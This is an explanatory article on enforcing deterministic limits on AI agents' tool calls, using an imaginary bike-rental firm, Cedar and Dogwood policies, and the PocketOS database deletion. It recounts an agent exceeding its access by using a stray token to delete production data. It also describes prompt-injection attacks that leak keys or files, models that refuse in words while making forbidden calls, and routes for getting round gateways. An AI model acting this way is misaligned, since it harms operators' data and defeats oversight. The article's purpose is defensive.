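# Rate limits, data-access rules and tool-safety rules for AI agents

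## What these rules are and what they decide

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to tools and gives it the results. The agent affects the world only through those tools, which may issue refunds, open customer records or delete files. Rate limits, data-access rules and tool-safety rules are checks in ordinary code that run before a request reaches a tool. The code allows or denies each request without using a language model. A rate limit caps how often the agent may do something, or how much it may spend. A data-access rule restricts whose records it may read, and a tool-safety rule restricts what a risky tool may act on.

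Engineers have long applied checks like these to human users and ordinary programs. An agent's requests come from a model, and its next request depends on the text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, therefore argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce limits outside the model.

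### How an agent calls a tool

Brindle is an imaginary company that rents out bicycles by the month in Europe and North America. Its support staff use an agent that handles billing, looks up customer records and keeps drafts and exports in a working folder. Each session (one run of related calls under one identifier) belongs to a logged-in staff member.

A customer has paid €45 for a month in which no bicycle arrived, and a staff member asks the agent to put this right. Brindle's program sends the model the conversation together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in structured form:

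```json
{
  "id": "call_0193",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "customer_id": "C-20418",
    "invoice_id": "INV-7731",
    "amount_cents": 4500,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "reason": "not_delivered"
  }
}
```

The three outer fields follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. No money has moved yet, because the model has only written text. Brindle's program reads the name and the arguments, calls the payment system, and sends the outcome back to the model under the same identifier. The model then writes another tool request, which repeats the loop, or writes its answer, which ends it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps and gives refunds as one example of a tool.

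A rule applies after the request and before its execution. If the rule denies the refund, the program doesn't call the payment system. It returns a result with an error flag and a reason, such as "daily refund limit reached for this customer". The model reads this like any other result and may explain the limit to the staff member or try something else.

### What a deterministic rule is

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database and returns allow or reject. The function calls no model and writes nothing. Some rules need one more input, namely what has already happened. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, therefore base each decision on the proposed call, on facts that trusted code fetches from the company's own systems, and on a history of earlier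 events. Put together:

decision = rule(tool name, arguments, current facts, past calls), where the decision is allow or deny.

Some systems add a third answer that puts the call before a person, as *Agentao* (2026) does.

"Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same decision. Two identical refund calls five minutes apart can get different decisions if the first used up the day's allowance, so a rule's inputs must include everything it depends on, including any relevant history, which is easy to overlook. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a specification for such checks, with a sample credential that allows an agent $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Its decision procedure compares the current call's arguments with the agent's limits. That is enough to enforce the per-payment limit, but the daily limit also requires a running total. AWS's *Policy in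 Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation of a commercial policy engine (a program that compares each call with a set of written rules), distinguishes conditions on the current request from conditions on the session so far, such as a count of calls or a sum spent.

The facts a rule uses must also come from a trustworthy source, such as a verified login or a database. An agent may read in a note that the customer has already approved a charge, but in the design of Sankar and colleagues, text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. AWS also lets a policy use outside signals, such as a score for how much a request looks like an attack. The policy can apply a fixed threshold to that score, but the score normally comes from a trained classifier, so the decision is only as consistent as the classifier.

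### Three rules for one company

Brindle needs one rule of each kind.

| Kind | Brindle's rule | Tool | What the rule needs besides the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most three refunds, and at most €200 in total, per customer account per day | `issue_refund` | The refunds that account has already had today |
| Data-access rule | A session may open only the records of customers in the staff member's own region | `get_customer` | The staff member's region, from the login; the customer's region, from the database |
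| Tool-safety rule | The agent may delete files only inside `/srv/agent/work` | `delete_file` | Where the file really is on the disk |

Suppose the customer with the missing bicycle has already had €170 refunded today. Another €45 would bring the total to €215, so the rate limit blocks it, even though the sum is modest and the reason is good. An employee in Dublin who covers Europe can have the agent open the record of a customer in Lyon, but not of one in Chicago, however the request is worded. The deletion rule is harder to apply than it looks, because a path can begin with the allowed folder and still lead outside it. In `/srv/agent/work/../billing/march.csv`, the two dots lead back out of the work folder to a billing file the agent is not allowed to delete.

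### Prompts, model judges and text filters

Brindle could instead write its refund cap into the prompt, as an instruction never to refund one customer more than €200 a day. The model would probably comply most of the time, but whether it complies on a particular call depends on the model, the rest of the conversation and anything an attacker has inserted into it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They asked an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions to email top-secret files to an outsider. When the prompt forbade such leaks, the agent still sent the files in all five trials. When a monitor checked its tool calls against written rules, the agent leaked nothing in any trial and still completed the legitimate version of the task. This shows that a check can prevent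 a leak that an instruction fails to stop, but five trials of one small model against one attack cannot give a general failure rate.

Prompt wording affects how often agents make forbidden tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in scenarios from regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, using a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that urged the model to use its tools. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied with the prompt by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. This variation makes a careful prompt worth having, but it also makes prompting a poor way to enforce a limit that has to hold.

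A second model, acting as judge, reads the proposed call and assesses it. The judge can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether a customer's rambling message amounts to consent. But it adds another model call and makes errors of its own, and the text that misled the first model may mislead it too. Sankar and colleagues used a model judge to review finished conversations in their tests, then audited 88 that it had flagged. Its mistakes included 18 objections to switching on roaming for a phone line. The policy allowed roaming because the line was abroad, and the judge had ignored evidence available to the system.

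Text filters, by contrast, screen what the model writes to the user, usually after it has acted. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a model that declined a request on data-protection grounds while, in the same exchange, calling the tools that fetched and exported the clinical data. A text filter would have had nothing in the reply to block. Even with the prompt that stressed safety, they counted 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden call. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a related gap in five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The tool versions of these requests named particular tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira guarded against this by also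 running requests that stated only a goal.

Conversely, rules on calls don't check the text of the agent's replies. In the customer-service and travel tests of Sankar and colleagues, attacks that aimed to produce a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2 per cent of runs with the rules on, against 41.0 per cent without. If Brindle's agent gives a customer dangerous advice about a brake repair, no rule on refunds or files will stop it. A company that wants to prevent both harmful calls and harmful replies also needs a filter on the text.

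### What determinism buys

Brindle can test its refund rule before customers use it by giving the function an account with three refunds today and confirming that it denies a fourth. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote 779 such tests for the functions that decided which calls in their benchmark counted as forbidden. A rule also gives the same answer when rerun on the same facts. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the records of their experiments, the decision procedure reproduced all 7,720 of its original verdicts. This makes disputes easy to settle. Unlike with a model's opinion, an auditor can work out the decision by hand a year later if the log entry holds the call, the facts and the name of the rule that failed.

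A deterministic rule can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for a simulated airline and audited what each one blocked. One gate fired 161 times, correctly each time. Another had a precision of 5 per cent, so about nineteen in twenty of the calls it blocked were legitimate. Badly drawn rules commonly cause such false blocks, and determinism makes them worse in one respect, because the rule will block the same call again if the agent retries it in the same circumstances.

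Incomplete rules are harder to spot because nothing visibly goes wrong. Palumbo and colleagues point out that enforcement cannot recover a condition that the policy's author left out. Brindle caps `issue_refund`, but if the agent also has a tool for adding account credit, it can give away any amount that way without breaking a rule. Sankar and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their decision procedure matches the meaning of the written policy, but they state that the proof does not catch errors or omissions in the policy itself.

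Finally, Palumbo and colleagues name two conditions for any guarantee. Complete mediation means that every relevant call passes through the check before it takes effect, and faithful observation means that the facts given to the check match reality. An agent with a general command line can delete a file without calling `delete_file`, so the check for Brindle's folder rule would never run. Some tools also run outside the company's systems. When a model uses Anthropic's hosted web search, for example, Anthropic runs the code, and the company's program normally receives the request only after the search is complete.

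On the evidence so far, denying a call does not make an agent more careful. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate whether or not anything was blocking them. Brindle should therefore expect agents to keep attempting forbidden calls, even when the rule stops each one.

### Default deny and least privilege

Suppose Brindle's developers add a `change_plan` tool and nobody writes a rule for it. Under default allow, the agent can use it at once, but under default deny, the policy engine refuses every call that no rule permits, so the agent can't use the tool until somebody decides who may use it and how. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks calls by tool name and argument, blocks any call that matches no rule. The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues allow any call that no gate rejects.

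The policies of Sankar and colleagues show how default deny combines with other rules. A call goes ahead only if

- at least one permit covers it,
- every requirement that applies to it holds,
- no prohibition applies to it, and
- none of these checks broke down for want of data.

For Brindle, a permit might allow the support agent to refund paid invoices, while the €200 cap is a requirement. A call that fails a requirement is denied, however broad the permit. A call that no permit covers is also denied, even if no rule prohibits it. Forgotten permits therefore block legitimate work, and someone has to keep adding them. For tools that move money or destroy data, wrongly refusing a call is usually better than wrongly allowing one, because a refused refund can go through an hour later, but a deleted file may be unrecoverable.

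Default deny blocks any call that isn't on the allowed list, but it doesn't determine how long that list should be. A default-deny policy with a single line permitting everything would block nothing. Least privilege limits the list to the permissions a program needs for its task, so the right list depends on the task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends email. An agent needs the tool when a user asks for an update to be sent to Alice. When the user asks only for a summary of unread mail, the agent doesn't need the tool, and a hostile message could use it to get data out.

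The standard applies to the arguments passed to a tool as well as to the tool itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it could run `ping`, which tests a network connection, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and then `ping` an address that contained them, so looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker. `ping` was on the approved list, and nothing restricted its arguments.

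Sometimes it is simplest not to let the model set an argument at all. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the program already knows, and suggests a refund function with no parameters, where the code supplies the order number. OpenAI offers this as a tip for making function calls work well, but it also limits what the agent can do. If a Brindle employee already has a customer's account open, the program can fill in `customer_id` from the screen, so the model cannot specify a different customer.

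## Choosing where the check runs

Brindle could put its refund cap in the agent's prompt, in the program that runs the agent, in `issue_refund` itself, on a gateway (a server between agents and their tools), or in the payment service. The location determines what information the check has, who can change it and which calls bypass it, even if the rule is worded the same way everywhere.

### Five places for a check

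A rule written in the prompt can influence the model but cannot check its requests, because those requests do not pass through the prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the rule, and for a coding agent that usually includes everyone who can edit the project's instruction file.

The agent program holds the conversation, the user's login and every tool call the model writes, so it is a good place to check a rule that depends on what the user asked for. If the agent has a command line, the program can also stop a command before it runs, but it can check only the command's text. For `python tidy.py`, that text gives only the script's name, and the requests the script sends to other systems don't pass through the agent program. The agent's developers can change the check, and so can the agent if it can write to the program's settings folder.

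A check inside the tool's code runs no matter which agent calls the tool. It has the exact arguments and can look up the customer's refunds for the day, though it usually has no record of the conversation or of calls to other tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that such checks are more robust than prompts, but argues that they become hard to audit when the logic is scattered over many tools. Brindle could still audit three rules this way, but a company with two hundred tools would have to read a lot of code to find out who can refund what.

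A gateway applies one set of rules to tool calls from many agents, and a security team can run it without changing the agents' code. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and the user's verified identity. It has the conversation only if the agent program sends it, and current refund totals only if it looks them up or keeps its own count. Calls to tools that run inside the agent program, such as a command line, don't pass through the gateway.

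The last place a check can run is the resource that carries out the action, such as a database, payment service or operating system. Every request must reach the resource to take effect, so a check there can cover even requests from forgotten scripts. A database can hide rows from a user, and an operating system can confine a program to one folder. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which sales and finance staff share one agent. A login token sent with each request identifies the employee's department, and the database returns only that department's records, whatever the agent asks for.

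Checks at the resource have their own gaps. If every request arrives with the same shared key, the database cannot tell an employee in Dublin from one in Chicago, so the AWS design passes the employee's identity along. An outside payment company enforces only the limits it offers, so Brindle may be unable to set a daily cap per customer there. The database's rules also no longer apply to customer records once the agent has copied them to its working folder.

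| Place | Information available to the check | Who can change it | Calls that never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation, but the model may ignore the rule | Anyone who edits the prompt or instruction files | All of them |
| Agent program | Conversation, user, each tool call as written | The agent's developers; the agent too, if it can edit the settings | Requests sent by scripts it starts; other agents and programs |
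| Tool's own code | Exact arguments, current data | The tool's owners | Other tools, scripts and direct requests to the same resource |
| Gateway | Tool name, arguments, verified user | A platform or security team | Local functions, command lines, direct requests |
| Resource | The actual operation and the credential behind it | The database administrator or outside provider | Use of copies held elsewhere |

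Brindle can use several of these at once. The region rule belongs in the database and the folder rule in the operating system, because an agent could bypass either check if it ran in a higher layer. The refund cap needs a running total per customer, so it fits best in the gateway or the refund tool, as long as every refund goes through whichever one is chosen.

### Every route and every key

Complete mediation requires a check that applies the rule on every route to the resource. Brindle's payment service has routes besides `issue_refund` that aren't on the tool list. These may include an old script that corrects invoices, the payment company's own website, and plain web requests to its API (the interface through which programs send it instructions).

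Whether an agent can take one of these routes depends mostly on the credentials it can obtain. An API token is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request, and the service normally lets whoever sends it do everything the token allows. The service cannot distinguish a billing script from an agent that found the token in a configuration file. If Brindle's agent has a command line and can read a file containing the payment key, it can make refunds without calling `issue_refund`, and the cap on that tool will not limit them.

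The payment key should be stored with the check, on the gateway or tool server, where the agent cannot read it. The agent gets a credential that works only at the gateway. If the agent calls the payment service directly, the service rejects the request.

Programmers' machines tend to hold many keys, so keeping credentials off them takes some work. Help Net Security's *AWS centralizes access, spending, and governance for Claude* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers using Claude Code sign in through the company's login system and receive a token that expires after an hour by default. Their laptops no longer store the cloud credentials. The short expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token while it is valid.

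That requires a token with limited permissions. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, made such tokens generally available in October 2026. According to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), the owner chooses which projects a token covers and whether it can only read or also write in each area, such as the database or file storage. Supabase's server for agents now checks those permissions on every tool call. Previously, anyone connecting an agent to that server had to give it a token with full access.

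Before relying on a rule, somebody at Brindle should log in with the agent's permissions and search for keys in configuration files, environment variables and old scripts. Trying each key against a test account will show which ones give access.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

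By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete storage.

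The agent then used `curl`, a command-line program that sends web requests, to send Railway's API the token and a single instruction, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the volume that held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

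When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the instructions it had broken. One was a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Crane took the reply as proof that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules had both failed. The reply is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model writes such an explanation afterward and it is not a log of what led to the call. The quoted rule also covers only git, a version-control program. Deleting a cloud storage volume plainly went against the rule's purpose, but its wording did not cover that case.

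Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events and confirms the main facts. An agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the API deleted the volume immediately. The same deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made in Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects.

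Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume itself. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery.

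Crane is still the only source for several details, including the staging task, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the wording of the instructions. Abdelwahab repeats that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but he doesn't say how Railway could know this independently. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page says only that the agent was "reportedly" running Claude Opus 4.6, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

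### What would have stopped the call

The written instructions did not stop the agent. A check in the code of a deletion tool would not have run, because the agent sent its request with `curl`. A gateway would have missed the request for the same reason, unless PocketOS had also kept the token off the machine or blocked direct connections to Railway. Railway runs a server for agents, with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent with a command line and a token from elsewhere can bypass that server, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

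The agent program, Cursor, could have stopped the command. Crane quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation of guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, though he doesn't say which settings PocketOS used. A filter for the word `volumeDelete` would have caught this request but missed the same request inside a script. If a person had to approve every command outside a short list, someone would have seen this one before it ran, but the approvals would have caused many interruptions.

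The surest place for the check was Railway's API, because the deletion request had to reach it to have any effect. The API did check the token, but the token allowed the deletion. Railway's *Public API* describes a narrower kind of token, the project token, which works in only one environment of one project. A project token for staging would have failed against a production volume.

Abdelwahab concludes that the right scope existed but that Railway's token page did not make it obvious. That is only partly convincing, because Crane needed the token to manage domains. If those domains belonged to the production system, he would have needed a production token. That token could probably have deleted the volume too, since Railway's documentation describes limits by project and environment but not by type of operation. Crane overstated his case when he wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited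 by environment, but he was right to ask for limits by operation, because a token that could only change domains would not have allowed the deletion.

Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The difference doesn't matter when designing a check, because an agent that can read a file has every key in it.

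### What Railway changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, a change recorded on 1 May in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of the backups. The API will still accept a request like the one from PocketOS's agent, but the owner now has two days to reverse it. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and an application may still be down until they do.

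Tokens have changed less. Abdelwahab promised to look again at the page where customers create them. In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators of a workspace, a team's shared area on Railway, could list and revoke all of its tokens. Previously, only the person who created a token could see or revoke it. The announcement covers workspace tokens, but the agent at PocketOS had used an account token. Workspace tokens are also powerful, and Railway's *access groups* advises customers to treat one as equivalent to administrator access.

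Some months after the incident, in the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token to give an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested using Railway's server for agents and giving the agent written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

### A gateway in practice

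AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. Suppose Brindle puts `issue_refund` behind it. The agent program first requests a list of tools from the gateway, which leaves out any that the policy would always refuse to this user. After the model writes a refund request, the program sends it to the gateway with proof of the employee's login, and the gateway's policy engine allows or denies it before the tool runs. Once Brindle has attached a policy, the gateway denies any request that no rule permits, and a single rule that forbids the refund overrides any number of rules that permit it.

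All this happens outside the agent's code, so a model misled by a hidden instruction cannot rewrite the rules, but it can still supply false arguments. One of AWS's examples allows refunds under $500, but not more than 90 days after the order. The policy takes the order date from the tool call, which the model wrote. If the model enters a later date, by mistake or because of an attack, the rule will allow a refund it should block. Brindle should take the date from its own order system.

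The gateway enforces rules only on traffic routed through it, according to the same article in which AWS calls it a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. If Brindle's `delete_file` runs as a function inside the agent program, AgentCore never receives the call. It would not have received PocketOS's `curl` command either.

Network restrictions can close some of these gaps. Le Fil IA's *Connecter Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway à des API privées* (2026) summarises an AWS design that places the agent in a part of the company network with no route to the internet. The agent reaches the gateway at a private address, and traffic between the gateway and the company's internal services passes through a central firewall in both directions. A `curl` request from the agent to an outside provider would not connect. A support agent can work this way more easily than a coding agent, which often has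 to download software.

Brindle should also confirm that the gateway is enforcing its rules, because a company can forget to turn off log-only mode after testing. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes this mode, in which the policy engine records whether it would have denied each call but lets the call through.

### When the check itself fails

A policy engine can time out, and the database that holds the day's refund totals can go down. When that happens, a check that fails open lets the call go ahead, while one that fails closed refuses it. Developers sometimes make a check fail open without noticing, by writing an error handler that treats a missing answer as permission.

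What happens when the check is unavailable depends partly on which component holds the payment key. If only the gateway holds it, refunds stop when the gateway stops. If the agent program holds the key and only queries a policy engine, the program's error handling determines whether refunds continue when the engine doesn't respond.

Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to break the check. An agent stuck in a loop could break it by accident, flooding the policy engine with requests until the engine stops responding, and then continue without limits. A call should fail open only when an hour of unchecked calls would do little harm, which suggests setting the default separately for each kind of call.

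Reads can fail open when everyone who uses the agent is allowed to see the data, as with Brindle's price list. Reads of customer records should fail closed, because Brindle cannot undo a disclosure and an agent that has read a record can pass it on in its next call.

Reversible writes, such as changing a customer's delivery address, should wait. The program can retry the check for a minute or so and then refuse the call. Although somebody can reverse an unchecked change later, that person first has to notice it, and reversing a thousand changes made overnight is much harder than reversing one. Brindle could make exceptions for particular tools, such as the one that saves draft replies, if it has tested the undo function and the agent program caps the number of unchecked calls.

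Irreversible writes should always fail closed. Refunds count as irreversible because Brindle cannot rely on customers to send money back. An employee with the right permissions can still issue an urgent refund by hand, and other refunds wait until the check is working again.

The same operation can move from one group to another when the resource changes. `volumeDelete` was irreversible for Railway's API customers until the company added the 48-hour delay. An undo function gives little protection if the agent's credential can also delete the backup.

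After a failure, the agent's next step depends on whether its call ran. Railway's documentation says reads are safe to repeat, but repeating a write that has already succeeded may duplicate it. If Brindle's check breaks before the refund request is sent, the agent can safely try again later. If the payment service received the request but its reply was lost, trying again could pay the customer twice. The program should return a different error message for each case, and in the second it should look up the refund before anyone repeats it.

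## Writing a rule from a business policy

Under Brindle's staff handbook, an agent may change a delivery address only before dispatch. A new employee would understand this at once, but a programmer who has to enforce it needs to know which tools can change an address, what counts as dispatch, and which system records it.

### From a sentence to a condition

The tool is `change_delivery_address`, which takes an order number and a new address. Brindle should also look for other tools that can change the address. If `update_order` can rewrite any field of an order, the rule has to cover that tool too, or Brindle has to stop it from writing the address field.

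The programmer then lists the facts the decision depends on and notes where each comes from. A trusted attribute comes from a verified login or a database, but any argument the model supplies in its own call may be wrong.

| Fact | Where it comes from | Trusted or model-supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The staff member's login | Trusted |
| Which order | `order_id` in the tool call | Model-supplied |
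| Whether the order has left the warehouse | The order database, looked up by that number | Trusted |
| The new address | `new_address` in the tool call | Model-supplied |

If the model supplies the wrong order number, the database returns an accurate status for the wrong order. The rule still prevents address changes to dispatched orders, but it can't ensure that the agent changes the order the customer meant. The program can reduce that risk by filling in the number from the employee's screen.

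Brindle's warehouse uses the statuses `placed`, `packed`, `dispatched`, `delivered` and `returned`. Allowing address changes only when the status is `placed` or `packed` is safer than allowing them whenever the "status is not `dispatched`", because the second condition would let the agent change the address for a bicycle that has already been delivered. If the warehouse later adds a status such as `with_courier`, the safer rule will refuse changes until somebody decides otherwise. The warehouse manager should confirm the list of allowed statuses, because the handbook doesn't say whether a packed bicycle with a printed label still counts as "before dispatch".

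The status can also change between the check and the update if a courier scans the parcel. The order system can prevent a late address change by repeating the condition in the update itself, so that the database writes the new address only if the order is still `placed` or `packed`.

When the rule denies a call, the agent reads a message such as this:

> Order B-5498 has left the warehouse, so this tool cannot change its address. Retrying will not help. The delivery team can ask the courier to redirect the parcel.

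An agent that is refused without being pointed to another route tends to repeat itself or give up. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a policy engine whose refusals name the failed argument and the check it failed. On long tasks, agents resolved 84 per cent of blocked actions within one retry. On short tasks, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, mostly because the policy had blocked the one action the task required. The refusal message shouldn't reveal anything the rule protects. If Brindle's region rule replied that a customer "is in Chicago", it would disclose part of the record it had just refused to open.

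The last decision is what to do by default. Brindle refuses the change if the order doesn't exist or has no recognised status. If the database doesn't respond, the program retries for a minute and then refuses with a different message, because trying again later may work.

### What has to go to a person

Suppose the handbook also says that the agent may change an address "only if the request is reasonable". No field in the order database records reasonableness. Brindle can turn part of this rule into conditions, such as that the new address is in the same country and that nobody has changed the address before. Some requests will still need judgement and should go to an employee, such as one from a customer who wants her bicycle sent to a neighbour she has never mentioned. A model judge could decide these instead, but the decision would no longer be deterministic.

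AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples of sentences that its policy engine cannot enforce:

- Agents should act in the customer's best financial interest.
- The agent should remove any social security number from a dispute before filing it.
- The agent may not send wire transfers at weekends or on US federal holidays.
- A customer may make at most ten transfers a day, counted across all sessions.

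Only the duty to act in the customer's interest requires human judgement. A company can enforce the other three requirements outside the engine, using ordinary code to remove a number from a text, consult a holiday calendar or keep a daily count. The engine only allows or denies calls, so it can't remove the number, but it can refuse a filing that contains one.

### The rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed and later gave to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Each rule begins with `permit` or `forbid` and names a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource (what the action affects). A `when` or `unless` clause can add conditions on these and on the context, which holds the other details of the request, such as the tool's arguments. Brindle's address rule takes two statements:

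```cedar
permit (
  principal in Group::"support",
  action == Action::"change_delivery_address",
  resource is Order
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"change_delivery_address",
  resource is Order
)
unless {
  resource has status &&
  ["placed", "packed"].contains(resource.status)
};
```

The `permit` lets support staff change addresses, and the `forbid` blocks the change unless the order is still in the warehouse. Neither uses the context, because the decision doesn't depend on the new address. According to AWS, Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` matches it and no `forbid` does. The order of the rules in the file doesn't matter.

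For example, a support employee asks the agent to change the address on order B-5512, which has the status `packed`. The employee belongs to the support group, and the action and resource match those in the `permit`, so the `permit` applies. The order has a status, and that status is on the list, so the `unless` condition is true and the `forbid` doesn't apply. Cedar therefore allows the call.

The same employee then asks about order B-5498, which has the status `dispatched`. The `permit` matches as before, but the status isn't on the list, so the `forbid` matches too. The `forbid` overrides the `permit`, so Cedar denies the call.

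A limit that must hold for everyone belongs in a `forbid`, because a request needs only one matching `permit`. If Brindle had put the dispatch condition in the `permit` and left out the `forbid`, neither call's result would have changed. But if somebody later added a broad `permit` for managers, they could change the address on dispatched orders.

`resource has status` tests whether the order has a status. Cedar ignores a rule whose condition causes an error, so without this test, an order with no status would cause Cedar to ignore the `forbid`, and the `permit` would allow the change. Cedar's validator can catch an optional field used without this kind of test, but according to Cedar's documentation, validation is optional and the engine can still evaluate policies that fail it.

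Cedar doesn't query the order database, so Brindle's program has to look up the order and pass its status to Cedar with the request. This is simple if Brindle runs Cedar inside its own tool server. In the published examples for AWS's gateway, the resource is the gateway itself, and the conditions use the user's login, the tool's arguments and the clock, but not the order's status. On that gateway, Brindle would have to get the status from an earlier tool call.

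### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Some rules, like Brindle's daily refund cap, depend on what has already happened. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a policy that allows only one refund per order.

A company can often store such history as a current fact. If Brindle's payment database stores the number of refunds for each order, a plain Cedar rule can require that number to be zero. But a business database is unlikely to record that the agent looked up an order before changing it, or opened a confidential file before writing to an outsider. For rules that depend on such events, the policy engine needs its own record of them.

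Dogwood, a policy language that AWS open-sourced around the end of July 2026, adds this record to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and the new conditions go in a `when temporal` clause. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event that the engine records: a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against this history and puts the result in the request's context, and Cedar then makes the decision.

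The operator `formerly within` asks whether a matching event happened during a stated period. `since within` asks whether something has remained true since an earlier event, and Dogwood can also count events or add up a field across them, as a spending cap requires. With `formerly within`, Brindle can write its dispatch rule for the gateway:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Orders___change_delivery_address",
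  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"brindle-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m AgentCore::Action::"Orders___get_order"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    output.dispatched: false
  }
};
```

The agent may change the address only if `get_order` returned the same order in the last five minutes and showed that it had not left. The status comes from the tool's recorded output, so the model cannot invent it. Brindle also needs a `permit` for `get_order`, because a denied lookup leaves an `error` in the history and the rule requires a `response`.

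This version is weaker than the Cedar rule in one way, since the status may be five minutes old. Even if a newer lookup shows the order as dispatched, the older response still satisfies `formerly within`. Brindle can fix that with `since within`, by requiring that no lookup has shown the order as dispatched since one showed it as not dispatched. The courier may still have collected the order after the last lookup, so the order system should keep its own check.

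A history rule that checks for the wrong event can block every call it covers. Suppose Brindle forbids a second address change within an hour of the first. The rule should check for an earlier `response`. The engine includes the call it is deciding on in the history, so a rule that checks for a `request` will always find the current one, and the agent will never be able to change an address.

### Sessions and limits in Dogwood

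Dogwood rules on AWS's service can use only the current session's history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller generates the session identifier and sends it with each request. If the policy engine contains any temporal rule, requests without an identifier fail. A new identifier starts an empty history.

Starting a new session makes a `permit` that requires an earlier lookup stricter, since the agent has to look up the order again, but a `forbid` that depends on an earlier event stops applying. If Brindle forbids outside emails after the agent has opened a confidential file, the agent could open the file in one session and send the email in the next. AWS similarly warns that rate limits are not a security control against a caller who chooses the session identifier. Brindle's program should therefore assign the identifier where the model can't change it and keep the same one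 for as long as the model retains the conversation.

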